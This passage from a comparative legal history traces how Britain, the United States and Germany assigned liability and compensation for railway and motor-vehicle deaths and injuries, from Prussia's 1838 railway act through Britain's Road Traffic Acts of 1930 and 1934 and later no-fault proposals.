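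British workers did not have to give up the right to sue in exchange for fixed payments. If the employer was legally responsible for negligence, the family could still choose to sue, and if the lawsuit failed, the court could award the fixed payment minus the costs the lawsuit had caused. Few workers had a strong claim, however, because Parliament did not abolish the fellow-servant rule until 1948. In *Coldrick v Partridge, Jones, and Co, Ltd* (1909), a colliery worker had died on his employer's free train because a man repairing the line was careless. The House of Lords held that the worker had accepted that risk, even though his day's work was over.

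The 1897 Act gave employers predictable costs. If Parliament had only abolished the fellow-servant rule, juries could have given every worker's family the kind of award railways had protested since the 1850s. Oliphant describes the Act as a compromise that the various interests could accept, and the Lords bargained over its details to the end. On 29 July 1897 the government let employers apply to replace a long-running weekly payment with a lump sum, once the workers' representatives had agreed.

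The Act did not require employers to insure, so a small builder could still be unable to pay compensation. An Act of 1906 extended the scheme to "any employment" and cut the waiting period to one week.

The new payments did not quickly make railway work safe. In 1899, the first full year of the scheme, 582 railway employees died and 15,584 were injured. These figures are a poor guide to the trend since the 1870s, because companies had under-reported staff accidents and the official definition of an accident had widened in 1895. But they alarmed the public, and in 1900 Parliament gave the Board of Trade power to make safety rules for railway work, combining liability with direct regulation as it had for passengers.

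### The Federal Employers' Liability Act

In the United States, accident law was mainly state law, but Congress could regulate the railroads through its power over commerce between states. On 11 June 1906 it made interstate railroads liable to their employees for negligence.

Two death claims tested the 1906 Act. Damselle Howard sued the Illinois Central and another railroad over the death of Will Howard, and N. C. Brooks sued the Southern Pacific over the death of Morris Brooks. The families lost in the U.S. Supreme Court on 6 January 1908, in *Damselle Howard v. Illinois Central Railroad Company* (1908). The justices split 5–4, according to Ballotpedia's *The Employers' Liability Cases*. The Court accepted that Congress could regulate the relations between railroads and workers engaged in interstate commerce, but held that the Act went too far because it also covered employees whose work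 was purely local.

Congress replaced the earlier law within four months. The bill in the Congressional Record (1908) applied to a worker only while he was employed in interstate commerce. Unlike New York's 1847 Act, it let a surviving husband benefit from a claim. The bill became law on 22 April 1908, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in January 1912 in the *Second Employers' Liability Cases* (1912). One of the cases concerned a locomotive fireman who died in Montana five months after the Act passed.

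The Federal Employers' Liability Act kept negligence as the test but made a railroad liable for the negligence of any employee, which ended the fellow-servant rule for the workers it covered. A victim's own negligence no longer defeated the claim, but it reduced the damages in proportion to his share of the blame. Until 1939, railroads could still argue that a worker had assumed the risk, except where they had broken a safety statute. Congress set no cap on damages, and railroads could not make workers sign away their rights.

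If a jury valued a family's loss at $2,900, about the same as the mason's £600, and found the dead man a quarter to blame, the family would receive $2,175. But if he had died because a rail broke from a flaw that nobody could have detected, the family would still get nothing, whereas a British family would have received the fixed payment.

In 1913 the U.S. Supreme Court held that relatives could recover damages only for financial loss, as under England's Lord Campbell's Act, and not for the loss of the victim's companionship.

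### Why American railroad workers kept a fault system

Workers' compensation spread through the states from 1911, usually replacing lawsuits against the employer. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, attributes these laws chiefly to the growth of factories. Gifford's model explains changes in accident law by how often and how badly a technology injures people, how hard it is to prove liability, and how useful the technology is.

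Railroads are a difficult case for that model. Railway work was at least as dangerous as much factory work, and it could be just as hard to prove who had caused an accident. British railway workers were among the first to receive no-fault compensation, while American railroad workers, who used much the same machines, remained under a law based on negligence.

The better explanation is that Congress had acted first. A valid federal law overrides state law on the same subject, so the states could not bring interstate railroad workers into their new schemes. In 1917 the Supreme Court applied this rule even to accidents where nobody had been negligent and workers could therefore recover nothing under the federal Act, so only Congress could have moved them to no-fault compensation.

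Railroad workers also had less reason than factory workers to want the change. The fellow-servant rule no longer barred their claims, and a family with good evidence could win far more from a jury than a state compensation scale would pay. Their unions later defended the 1908 Act for this reason, and the Act still governs their claims.

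## Strict liability in Germany: railways in 1838 and motor vehicles in 1909

Steam trains had carried passengers between Liverpool and Manchester for sixteen years before Parliament gave bereaved families a claim. Prussia, the leading state of northern Germany, acted sooner, making railway companies strictly liable for accidents in its Railway Act of 3 November 1838. Martín-Casals notes in *Technological Change and the Development of Liability for Fault* that the Act came only four days after the first Prussian line opened, a 34-kilometre route from Berlin to Potsdam. Prussia was then mainly agricultural and had almost no railway accidents of its own to learn from.

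### Savigny and section 25

Most of the Act set out the terms on which the state would license private railway companies. Section 25, which Brüggemeier (2012) translates in full in *Risk and Strict Liability*, made a company liable for all damage to the passengers and goods it carried, and to other people and their property. The company could avoid liability only by proving that the injured person was at fault or that an unavoidable outside event had caused the damage. "The risky nature of railways per se" did not count as such an event.

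In England, Dr Carpue had to prove that the Brighton company's staff were careless, but in Prussia he would only have had to show that the train had injured him.

The responsible ministry had planned a milder rule that would presume the company was at fault. Prussia's State Council then asked for a written opinion from Friedrich Carl von Savigny, the most influential German scholar of Roman law, and his advice shaped the final text. Savigny was an unlikely person to give this advice, since he had argued in 1814 against a single German civil code and his academic work showed little interest in liability without fault.

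Savigny borrowed his rule for passengers from Roman law. Shipmasters, innkeepers and stable-keepers were liable for a customer's property even if they had not been careless, unless an act of God destroyed it. Savigny compared a railway to an inn and applied the rule to travellers as well as their goods. English judges applied such a rule only to goods.

For landowners he used a different argument. Sparks from an engine could burn a field without anyone being careless. The state was already forcing landowners to sell land to the railways, and if the neighbours also had to bear the cost of fires, they would in effect lose more property without compensation. The Prussian code of 1794 followed the same principle, requiring the state to compensate anyone who had to give up rights for the common good. According to *Die Entwicklung der öffentlich-rechtlichen Gefährdungshaftung*, a German dissertation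 on state liability, a royal order of 1831 had limited the principle to losses of property, so it would have been little use to an injured passenger.

Savigny also had to explain why factories and steamboats, which used equally dangerous machines, should remain under the ordinary rule of fault. He answered that a railway was so long that its owners could not take effective precautions along the whole line. This argument is more convincing for sparks than for collisions, which better signalling could prevent.

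### Why Prussia acted so early

The historian John Kleeberg, whom Martín-Casals quotes, explains the Act as serving the Junkers, Prussia's landowning nobility. Brüggemeier agrees that Savigny's concern for neighbouring land protected their interests. Martín-Casals considers this explanation too simple. The courts were certainly not generous to landowners, refusing to compensate consequential losses and using various legal devices to reject most claims.

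NPRI's *How a Prussian Junker’s power obsessions framed modern work comp systems* also takes another explanation from Kleeberg, that railways brought mass accidents and publicity about them. Prussia had not had a mass railway accident by November 1838, so publicity at home cannot have been the cause, though Prussian officials could certainly read about English railways.

The timing probably had more to do with how Prussia built railways. It treated them as privately owned public highways, and the Act even allowed the state to take lines over later. The government had to decide in advance who could build, on whose land and on what conditions, and liability was one of those conditions. In England, Parliament authorised lines one at a time in private Acts and left liability for accidents mostly to the judges.

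Lawyers also disagree about how new the rule was. Eckardt (1999), in *The Evolution of the German Tort Law in the 19th Century*, calls it a complete break with centuries of German law based on negligence. Fault was the usual test across Europe by then, but Jansen, in *The development of legal doctrine in Europe*, shows that earlier lawyers had interpreted it very broadly. German law teachers had treated dropping a teacup when startled by a gunshot as fault. The Spanish writer Molina argued that people could sometimes carry on a dangerous activity only if they implicitly agreed to pay for the accidents. Savigny therefore had more to draw on than Eckardt's account suggests.

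### How strict the rule was in practice

The Act's drafters had thought of railway workers only as people who might cause accidents, but the courts let injured workers claim under section 25. In England, the fellow-servant rule barred most such claims.

For its first two or three decades, section 25 was much less strict than it looks. Companies could exclude their liability by contract, and they soon did so regularly in their terms for passengers and employees. The German commercial code of 1861 stopped this for passengers, and a Prussian Act of 1869 stopped it for employees. Even slight carelessness by the victim also defeated the whole claim.

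Most other German states had no such statute, but some courts reached similar results by stretching the idea of fault. In an 1861 case over damage from sparks, an appeal court in Munich held that running a locomotive was in itself a culpable act, so the railway was liable however careful it had been.

### The Imperial Liability Act of 1871

An Act of 1871 extended strict liability for railways to the whole of the new German Empire. If the operation of a railway killed or injured anyone, whether passenger, worker or bystander, the company had to pay unless it proved an act of God or the victim's own fault. The company could not contract out of its liability, and the Act set no cap. Older laws, including section 25 of Prussia's 1838 railway law, still governed damage to property.

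Under the German rule, Pym's family would not have needed to prove anything about the patched rail that figured in the Hatfield crash. To avoid liability for the deaths at Sonning Cutting, the Great Western would have had to show that the landslip was an act of God, and the evidence of an earlier slip would have made that hard. German law also allowed annuities for dependants, so a court could have ordered yearly payments to the mason's family instead of calculating a lump sum.

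Some reformers wanted the same rule for mines, factories and other dangerous industries, but heavy industry resisted. The Act made these employers liable only when a manager or someone else who represented the business was at fault. The family of a stoker killed by a boiler explosion on a locomotive could therefore claim without proving carelessness, while a family bereaved by a similar explosion in a factory had to prove that someone in charge had been careless. Brüggemeier writes that the rule for factories and mines never had much practical effect.

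The 1871 Act helped create a new liability insurance business in Germany. Brüggemeier argues that this encouraged stricter liability, because courts were more willing to make a firm pay when it could pass the cost to an insurer.

### Accident insurance from 1884

Workplace accidents remained a political problem after 1871, and in 1884 the German government turned from lawsuits to insurance. It required industrial employers to join and pay for a scheme that compensated injured workers and the families of those who died. Moses (2019) describes the 1884 law as the first major one to deal with the distress that workplace injuries and deaths caused. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor, also hoped it would win industrial workers over to the state and away from the socialist parties and trade unions.

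Because insurance was compulsory, a family's compensation did not depend on whether one employer could pay. Guinnane and Streb, in *Incentives that saved lives*, find that the scheme compensated workers and survivors as intended but did not stop the growth in accidents. They blame the way the law set premiums, which depended more on the record of a whole group of firms than on each firm's own. Suppose a hundred firms share their costs equally, and one causes an extra 1,000 marks of claims by neglecting its machines. That firm pays only 10 marks, so it has little financial reason to repair them.

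### The Motor Vehicle Act of 1909

The German Civil Code came into force in 1900 and based liability mainly on fault. Its drafters had begun work before cars mattered and had deliberately kept stricter rules out. Strict liability for each new machine therefore required a separate statute.

Germany had few cars when the legislators started work. The first official count, in 1907, found about 10,000 private cars and 15,000 motorcycles. But people already complained of "reckless speeding" and rowdy drivers, according to von Gadow (2002), in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* (the taming of the car through strict liability). Trains stayed on their tracks, whereas a car could come from any direction on any road, and its danger depended on the driver as well as the machine. A 1906 draft of the law prompted a counter-draft, and another draft followed in 1908. The Act is dated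 3 May 1909.

Germany's 1909 motor vehicle law made a vehicle's keeper (*Halter*) liable if its operation killed or injured someone or damaged property. The courts identified the keeper by asking who used the vehicle on their own account and had control over it, so the keeper was not always the owner. A driver who was not the keeper was liable only for fault, but the law presumed fault unless the driver disproved it.

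The keeper could escape liability by proving that an unavoidable event had caused the accident. The Act's main examples were accidents caused by the victim, an outsider or an animal, and these counted only if the keeper and driver had taken the greatest possible care. If a child ran in front of a car, the keeper would have to pay if the driver had been speeding, but the family might get nothing if the driver had been going slowly and had braked at once. Courts heard many cases on this defence, and von Gadow's study of the decisions of Germany's highest court spends about ninety pages on it. Under strict liability, victims no longer had to prove carelessness, but courts still had to judge how people had driven.

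The Act did not cover slow vehicles, and it excluded passengers and people working on the vehicle. If a car left the road and killed a pedestrian and the driver's friend in the passenger seat, the pedestrian's family could claim from the keeper without proving fault, but the friend's family could not. Legislators extended the Act to passengers of public carriers such as taxis in 1939, to all paying passengers in 1957 and to people riding free only in 2002.

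| | Prussian railways, 1838 | Railways in the Empire, 1871 | Motor vehicles, 1909 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was liable | Company | Company | Keeper |
| Who could claim without proving fault | Passengers, bystanders and, through the courts, workers | Anyone killed or injured | Mostly people outside the vehicle |
| Defence besides the victim's own fault | Unavoidable outside event | Act of God | Unavoidable event despite the greatest care |
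| Cap | None | None | Per person and per accident |

### Strict liability with a cap

The 1909 Act was the first of these laws to limit what the defendant had to pay. One cap applied to each person killed or injured and another to the accident as a whole, so if a lorry ran into a crowd, the families might have to share a limited sum. Brüggemeier explains that the caps were meant to hold down insurance premiums, so that keepers could afford cover.

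This was close to the bargain that the Royal Commission on Railways had proposed for Britain in 1867. But the German Civil Code still applied to road accidents, so a family whose loss exceeded the limit could sue under it if they could prove fault. The British Parliament had made a similar arrangement in 1905, when it let farmers recover up to £100 for crops burnt by railway sparks without proving negligence, but still required proof for larger losses.

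By this time motorists had formed clubs, including an Imperial Automobile Club, and much of the Act suited them. It gave careful keepers a defence that railway companies lacked, and it capped what keepers could owe for an accident that was not their fault. The clubs may not have dictated these terms, however, since the caps also served a separate purpose.

The Act did not require keepers to insure. If a keeper had neither insurance nor the money to pay, the victim's family could win its claim without proving carelessness and still receive nothing. The first motorists were mostly rich, but motorcycles already outnumbered cars in 1907, and as vehicles became cheaper, more keepers must have been unable to pay compensation for a death.

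Germany did not make motor insurance compulsory until 1939, thirty years after the Motor Vehicle Act, although in 1922 it had made aircraft operators strictly liable up to a cap and required them to insure from the start. Denmark was the first country to require motor insurance, in 1918, according to *Compulsory Automobile Insurance in Europe* (Astill, 1969). Britain, which kept negligence as the test for cars, had required it since 1931.

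### Whether strict liability slowed railways or cars

Railway building in Prussia did not obviously suffer under the liability rule. By 1879 Germany had almost 43,000 kilometres of track, nearly 27,000 of them in Prussia. France, whose courts had no such statute, had 17,440 kilometres in 1870. Berlin had become a railway hub by 1846, eight years after its first line opened, according to *Shifting Lines, Entangled Borderlands*, and by the 1870s Prussian railways were carrying nearly 35 million passengers a year. Brüggemeier concludes that the rule did not hinder the network's growth.

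That conclusion is probably right, but it is weaker evidence for strict liability than it seems. Companies could contract out of much of their liability while they were building the early lines, and the courts rejected many landowners' claims. The Prussian government also wanted railways to move troops and put money into them. Nobody can say how much track Prussia would have had under a negligence rule.

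A large effect is unlikely, though, because British companies' passenger claims came to about one and a half per cent of receipts in 1875. Strict liability would have added claims for accidents in which nobody was careless, but even if it had doubled the total cost, few promoters would have abandoned a line over it.

There is much less evidence for cars. France had the first boom in car ownership, and Germany was already behind when it counted its vehicles in 1907, so the 1909 Act cannot have caused that lag. The First World War began five years after the Act and disrupted motoring, so the Act's effect is hard to isolate. Cars did spread widely in Germany under strict liability, but this shows only that the rule did not prevent their adoption.

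## Motor cars in Britain and the Road Traffic Act 1930

Britain had regulated self-propelled road vehicles for nearly fifty years when Germany passed its Motor Vehicle Act in 1909. That year an English court decided that someone hurt in a motor accident had to prove negligence, and Parliament has never replaced that rule for ordinary cars. Its main reform, in 1930, required motorists to have insurance.

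### The red flag

The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited steam engines on public roads to ten miles an hour, or five in towns. In 1865 Parliament passed a stricter law, now known as the Red Flag Act. It cut the limits to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three. One of them had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag to warn people with horses.

The lawmakers had in mind traction engines, which could weigh fourteen tons, rather than cars. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), an American law review article, quotes MPs who spoke of fatal accidents and of nine-foot-wide engines on twelve-foot roads. Carriage operators and railway companies, which stood to lose business, also lobbied for strict rules. One MP, Ayrton, objected that an engine doing two miles an hour in London would obstruct traffic more than one doing ten.

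An Act of 1878 ended the requirement that the person walking ahead of a road locomotive carry a red flag, and shortened the distance they had to keep to twenty yards, though popular accounts usually have the flag surviving until 1896. The Locomotives on Highways Act of 1896 let light vehicles travel without anyone walking in front, at up to fourteen miles an hour. Motorists celebrated with a drive from London to Brighton. According to a disputed story, Lord Winchelsea tore up a red flag at the start.

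Many writers also blame these Acts for a thirty-year delay that let France, Germany and the United States overtake Britain in making cars. *Boiler Wrecks* reports this view without trying to prove it. The rules must have held back heavy steam vehicles, and nobody would buy a car that had to follow a man on foot. But Daimler and Benz introduced the petrol engine to the public only in the 1880s, so the law could have delayed British cars by only about ten years.

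On 17 August 1896 a car giving demonstration rides in the grounds of the Crystal Palace hit and killed Bridget Driscoll, a woman in her forties from Croydon. Historians usually count her as the first pedestrian in Britain to die in a motor car accident. The new Act had received royal assent three days earlier but did not take effect until November, so its higher speed limit cannot have caused her death. The inquest jury ruled the death accidental. The jurors could no longer impose a deodand on the car, as they could have fifty years earlier, and her family could only sue under Lord Campbell's Act, which meant proving that the driver had been careless.

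### Why the courts chose negligence

The Locomotive Acts regulated how owners ran their engines, but judges mostly decided who paid for the damage, and at first they favoured the victims. Oliphant describes a case from 1861 in which a traction engine frightened a coachman's horses, which threw him off his carriage. Nobody could show that the owner could have built or run the engine more safely. Chief Justice Erle told the jury that the owner's knowledge of the risk was enough to make him liable, because he had no right to make a profit "at the expense of the security of the public".

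In *Powell v Fall* (1880), a spark from a traction engine set fire to a haystack. The engine met the legal requirements and nobody had been careless, but the Court of Appeal made the owner pay. Lord Bramwell argued that anyone who used a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it did. If the profits from using the machine "will not pay for the damage, it is mischievous to the public", he said, and the law ought to suppress it.

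Suppose an engine earns its owner £100 a year after wages and coal, and sets fire to £30 worth of hay that no precaution could have saved. The owner can compensate the farmers and keep £70, so the engine does more good than harm. If it burns £150 worth of hay, it destroys more than it earns, and a rule that makes the owner pay for the damage will stop him using it. Under a negligence rule, a careful owner would owe nothing and would keep running the engine.

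Lawyers initially expected the courts to apply the same rule to cars. But Justice Blackburn, in the *Rylands v Fletcher* judgment on which strict liability was based, had said that it did not suit ordinary traffic. He thought people who used a highway or owned property beside it accepted the risks that no care could prevent. This argument is more convincing for horses, which everyone had always had to live with, than for a new and faster machine that most pedestrians did not own.

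The question came to the Court of Appeal in *Wing v London General Omnibus Company* (1909). Wing was a passenger on a motor bus travelling at about five miles an hour on a road greasy from rain. The bus skidded as the driver tried to avoid other traffic, and hit an electric lamp post. She injured her foot trying to get out. Her lawyers argued that the driver had been negligent, or that the company had created a nuisance by putting a dangerous machine on the road. The jury found for her on nuisance, because the company knew that its buses tended to skid, but the trial judge ruled that the evidence did not support the verdict.

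The Court of Appeal agreed with him. It accepted that strict liability might apply to an "undue and improper use" of the highway, but found no evidence that motor buses were unmanageable enough for their use to qualify. All vehicles had defects, and a motor bus had better brakes and no horses to take fright. In any case, the judges thought it was not their job to decide which kind of vehicle was safer. A majority also found too little evidence of negligence, so she received nothing.

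Germany's Act of 1909 would not have helped her, since it excluded passengers. But a German pedestrian hit by the same bus could have claimed from its keeper without proving fault, while an English pedestrian now had to show that the driver had been careless. The legal scholar J. R. Spencer, whom Oliphant quotes, calls *Wing* in some ways "the most significant event" in twentieth-century English accident law.

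Lawyers tried another argument in *Phillips v Britannia Hygienic Laundry* (1923). An axle broke on the laundry's lorry, and a wheel came off and damaged Phillips's vehicle. The axle's dangerous condition breached safety regulations, but the laundry had not been careless, because it had recently sent the lorry to a competent firm for an overhaul. Phillips argued that the breach alone made the laundry liable. The Court of Appeal held that owners owed this duty to the public, which enforced it through fines, and that Parliament had not meant to make every owner guarantee that a vehicle was roadworthy. From then on, the family of a pedestrian killed by a loose wheel would have had to prove that someone, perhaps a mechanic, had been careless.

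### Claims that nobody could collect

The government first collected national figures for road accidents in 1926, when 4,886 people died in about 124,000 accidents. By 1930 deaths had risen to 7,305, and just over half of the dead were pedestrians. In the London police area, road deaths rose from 123 in 1904 to 1,322 in 1930, according to Hansard (1932).

Large numbers of wage earners now owned motor vehicles, and unlike a railway company, the owner of a second-hand motorcycle often could not pay damages for a death. Suppose a careless motorcyclist kills the mason from the earlier examples, and a jury again values the family's loss at £600. The court adds £50 for legal costs. The rider has only £35 and already owes other people £50, so he goes bankrupt. His £35 is divided among debts of £700, and each creditor receives a twentieth of what he is owed. The family gets £32 10s. towards its £50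 legal bill, so although it proved both the negligence and its loss, it is £17 10s. worse off than if it had never sued.

Even a driver's insurance did not always help the victim. In Hansard (1929) the Attorney General, Sir William Jowitt, described a pedestrian who won about £500 from a company whose driver had knocked him down. The company was insured but went into liquidation before it paid him. The insurer's contract was with the company, so the insurer had to pay the liquidator, who shared the money among all the creditors. If the company had owed £4,500 to others and had no other assets, the pedestrian would have received £50 of his £500. One judge suggested that a man of doubtful solvency could best help his creditors by causing an expensive accident, because they would share the insurance money.

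MPs gave other examples in the same debate. One driver seriously injured a man and his daughter and left them lying in the road. The police traced him, and a court awarded the victims more than £2,000. The driver promptly filed for bankruptcy, and his insurer refused to pay, partly because he had been driving without a licence. Another driver killed one man and badly injured a second. He was short-sighted but saw perfectly with glasses, and had told his insurer that he had no defect of eyesight, so the insurer rejected the claims. The driver then died, which ended the claims against him under the old maxim that a personal action dies with the person.

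Deak writes in *Compulsory Liability Insurance Under the British Road Traffic Acts* that people who won judgments against motorists "more often than not found their debtors insolvent". He gives no figures, and many motorists had chosen to insure, so this is probably an exaggeration. But the problem was common enough that judges complained about it, and by October 1929 the Commons had twice voted unanimously for third-party insurance.

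### Compulsory insurance

The main law on motor traffic was still the Motor Car Act of 1903, which set a speed limit of twenty miles an hour. Parliament had meant it to last three years, but kept renewing it and eventually made it permanent. In 1925 Earl Russell introduced a bill to require at least £5,000 of cover for each vehicle. Commercial Motor's *Road Transport Matters in Parliament* reports that Russell did not expect the bill to get past its first reading and mainly wanted suggestions.

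In 1928 the government set up a Royal Commission on Transport under Sir Arthur Griffith-Boscawen. In its first report, in July 1929, the Commission called new legislation "greatly overdue" and recommended that every owner of a motor vehicle should have insurance or some other security against claims for death and injury. A bill followed in November. Herbert Morrison, the Labour transport minister, told the Commons that practically all of it followed the Commission's advice (Hansard, 1930). He thanked his Conservative predecessor for much of the preparation and Russell for taking the bill through the Lords.

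The Road Traffic Act 1930 made it an offence, from 1 January 1931, to use a motor vehicle on a road without third-party insurance, or to let someone else do so. The penalty was a fine of up to £50 or three months in prison, and the court could also ban the offender from driving. Owners had to show a certificate of insurance to license a vehicle. Local authorities were exempt, and anyone could deposit £15,000 with the court instead of buying insurance.

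The compulsory policy had to cover death and injury without any limit on the amount, and Britain did not cap damages. Germany did cap them but did not require insurance. The British policy did not have to cover damage to property, the motorist's own employees at work, or passengers who rode free, so a mason killed as a pedestrian was covered, but a friend riding in the car that hit him might not be.

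Insurers and motorists both opposed compulsory insurance at first. The government won the insurers' cooperation without taking power to fix premiums, and the insurers agreed not to raise premiums for the time being. In Hansard (1931), two months after the scheme began, Morrison said he knew of no increase. Six years after the Act, Deak found few complaints about the cost.

The same Act abolished the speed limit for private cars. Morrison argued that hardly anyone obeyed it, including members of both Houses, and that any fixed limit would encourage drivers to think it was always safe to drive at that speed. He relied instead on heavier penalties for dangerous driving. Parliament thus made it easier to collect damages after an accident while removing the best-known rule meant to prevent one. In 1934 it brought back a limit of thirty miles an hour in built-up areas.

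### Closing the gaps

Jowitt's bill became the Third Parties (Rights Against Insurers) Act 1930, which Parliament passed shortly before the Road Traffic Act. If an insured person went bankrupt, the victim took over that person's rights against the insurer. Under this rule, the pedestrian in Jowitt's case would have received his whole £500.

However, the victim got only the rights the driver had. If the driver had broken a condition of the policy or lied to obtain it, the insurer could still refuse to pay. The Road Traffic Act cancelled conditions about what the driver did after the accident, such as reporting it late, but not those about the driver or the car. Atkinson, the MP for Altrincham, had warned in 1929 that compulsory insurance would disappoint people unless Parliament dealt with unfair conditions. He had also proposed that insurers hold the money in trust for the victim, so that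 the claim would survive if the driver died or spent the money. The government kept its narrower wording.

Insurers soon used these gaps to refuse claims when a car was in poor condition or carried too many people. Victims might have to sue the driver and then bankrupt him before finding out whether the policy was valid. In Hansard (1931), an MP pointed out that compulsory insurance gave victims nothing if the motorist also died in the accident. Morrison replied that Parliament had considered the question only a few months earlier.

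The Road Traffic Act 1934 required insurers to pay once the victim had won a judgment, even if they could have refused to pay their own customer. Insurers could no longer refuse victims because of policy conditions about the driver's age or health, the state of the car, or how many people it carried. They could still avoid paying if they persuaded a court that the driver had obtained the policy by hiding or misstating something that would have influenced a prudent insurer. In the case of the short-sighted driver, the insurer would have had to prove that his need for glasses mattered to a prudent insurer. A separate Act of 1934 let victims claim against a dead driver's estate.

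Victims could also lose out if the insurer failed. Astill, who worked for an insurance company, reports that a few motor insurers went into liquidation in the early years despite the £15,000 deposit required by law. Acts of 1933 and 1935 let the Board of Trade investigate weak companies and ask a court to close them. In 1937 a committee under Sir Felix Cassel recommended a central fund, paid for by insurers, for victims who were still left uncompensated, but the Second World War delayed it.

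Insurers did not want a fund created by statute, so in 1946 they agreed with the government to set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which every authorised motor insurer joined. The Bureau paid judgments that victims won against uninsured drivers and took over the right to recover the money from those drivers. Insurers contributed in proportion to their motor premiums. They also agreed among themselves that the insurer that had issued a policy on the vehicle would pay the victim, even if the policyholder had lied or a thief had been driving.

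If the motorcyclist who killed the mason had no insurance, the Bureau would now pay the family its £600 and costs. Law-abiding motorists bore the expense through their premiums, since insurers recovered little from the drivers at fault. Until a formal agreement in 1969, the Bureau made only voluntary payments when the driver could not be found, because Cassel's committee had feared that motorists would invent a vanished second car to explain an accident.

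Sixteen years passed between the Act and the Bureau, although MPs had pointed out several of the gaps before the Act became law. The war explains part of the delay. Parliament also seems to have hoped that insurers would pay willingly, and closed each gap only when they did not.

### The strict-liability bills

All these reforms helped people who could prove negligence. Lord Danesfort, a Conservative peer, wanted to help those who could not. Between 1932 and 1934 he introduced three bills to let pedestrians and cyclists, or their families, claim from a motorist without proving fault:

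| Year | Lords vote on second reading | Government's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 22 to 8 | Abstained | Danesfort paused it at the government's request |
| 1933 | 31 to 2 | Voted for it, to send it to a select committee | Ran out of time |
| 1934 | 19 to 14 | Voted against it | Passed the Lords, but got no time in the Commons |

Under the 1934 version of the bill, the vehicle's owner paid unless the victim's own negligence was the sole cause of the accident. If the victim was partly to blame, the damages fell in proportion. This was stricter than the German Act, which excused unavoidable accidents. In 1932 the Lord Chancellor, Lord Sankey, compared a fast car to a tiger, whose owner was liable if it got loose on the highway. He thought it fair to make the motorist prove a defence, but objected that the bill allowed only one. Of the countries he had checked, only Poland and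 Czechoslovakia were that strict.

Danesfort's best argument was that dead pedestrians could not testify and injured ones often remembered little. In Hansard's *Road Traffic Compensation for Accidents*, another peer quotes an official analysis of fatal accidents, which found that in nearly 68 per cent of cases the pedestrian or cyclist was dead or too badly hurt to give an account. Those who did sue faced an insurer with far more money. A Scottish girl knocked down in February 1929 went through four hearings before the House of Lords awarded her £750 in May 1932. Viscount Cecil cited Poplar Hospital in east London, which could recover treatment costs from insurers only when the motorist was liable. Insurers had not paid its bill for a single injured child in the first year of compulsory insurance.

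The Earl of Halsbury, a lawyer, said it was shocking to make anyone prove his innocence. Lord Mount Temple, a former transport minister, objected that a motorist who hit a farmer's gig would have to pay the farmer, while an injured motorist would still have to prove the farmer's negligence. Earl Howe, a racing driver who spoke for motorists, feared that pedestrians would become careless and argued that higher premiums would hurt wage earners who owned motorcycles. The trade paper Commercial Motor argued in *Whose Are the Risks of the Road* that it was wrong to treat motor vehicles as intruders because the public demanded them.

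The two sides disagreed about who caused accidents. Opponents of the bill quoted the London police, who blamed pedestrians for 678 of 885 fatal accidents in 1930, or 77 per cent. Earl Buxton, who supported the bill, cited a transport ministry study of 1,618 accidents outside London, which attributed only 5 per cent to pedestrians. The figures covered different places and kinds of accident, so they do not directly contradict each other. The police figure is probably too high, because the surviving witness was often the driver.

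A select committee heard twenty witnesses in 1933 and unanimously supported a change. To the complaint that blameless motorists would have to pay, it answered that compensation was a duty "not so much of the individual motorist" as of motorists as a whole, who would share the cost through insurance (Hansard, 1934). Lord Darling, a former judge, was not persuaded. He had made no claim after a motor vehicle knocked him down and damaged his voice, because he did not think the driver was at fault.

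The government came out against the bill in June 1934. The Earl of Plymouth said that it broke with the common law, would raise premiums and might make drivers more reckless, since having to pay would no longer mean they had been at fault. The last point was weak because compulsory insurance already meant that insurers, not drivers, paid the damages, as Lord Mount Temple had pointed out when he opposed the bill in 1932. Nobody knew how much premiums would rise, because insurers refused to give an estimate.

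The bill passed the Lords on 26 June, but ministers had already said that the Commons would have no time for it. Motoring organisations followed it closely. *No-Fault Compensation on the Roads in Twentieth Century Britain* (Bartrip, 2010) cites minutes of their Motor Legislation Committee from four days after the first Lords debate and three weeks after the last.

### Later no-fault proposals

After the war, reformers turned from strict liability to no-fault compensation, which would pay anyone injured on the roads whether or not a driver was to blame. Bartrip traces a long series of proposals. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Parker, discussed the idea in a 1965 lecture, when Saskatchewan, Canada, already had such a scheme. The law professors Elliott and Street published a book on it in 1968, and the law reform group Justice issued a report in 1974.

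In 1975 the House of Lords dismissed an appeal by Clifford Snelling, who had suffered brain damage at the age of seven when a car hit him on his bicycle. Under the existing rule he received nothing because the motorist was not to blame. The Bureau paid only where a driver was liable, so it could not help him either.

In 1978 a royal commission under Lord Pearson, set up after the Thalidomide drug disaster, recommended a no-fault scheme for road injuries that would still have let victims sue for negligence. Ministers discussed the proposal and the Commons debated it that November, but Labour lost office the next year and the scheme was not adopted. The Lord Chancellor's Department consulted on another scheme in 1991, also without result.

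The success of compulsory insurance probably made these schemes harder to pass. Before 1930 the injustice was obvious when a court awarded a family £600 and the family collected £32. By the 1970s, families who won in court got their money, and those who could not prove negligence were less visible. In *Fair compensation*, the road victims' charity RoadPeace still calls for a rule presuming drivers liable when they hit pedestrians or cyclists. Victims must still generally prove fault, although the insurer must pay first if a self-driving car causes the accident.

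## Motor cars in the United States: compulsory insurance and no-fault plans

American judges kept negligence as the test for car accidents, as English judges did in *Wing*, and American families had the same trouble collecting from drivers who could not pay. Massachusetts made insurance compulsory in 1927, four years before Britain, but by 1968 only two other states had done the same.

### Owners, drivers and guests

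In September 1905, Percy Pybus drove a car fast down Washington Street in Atlanta, where children were skating, and killed a boy named Branch Lewis. Pybus was 19, inexperienced and unlicensed. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, who kept it at a garage, and the boy's mother sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage. Like other families of people killed by cars, she relied on the kind of death statute that legislatures had passed with railways in mind. It let her claim only against someone legally responsible for the death, and Pybus had not been driving on the defendants' business.

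The mother's lawyers argued that a car was like a ferocious animal, whose owner had to answer for the harm it did. In *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907), Judge Powell of the Georgia Court of Appeals rejected this, writing that the thing to fear was "the ferocity of those who drive them". He also held that leaving a car where a responsible person could take it did not make the owner liable for what that person did. A criminal court had already convicted Pybus of involuntary manslaughter, and Powell said he would have been liable to the mother too. But at 19, Pybus was probably the person least able to pay her.

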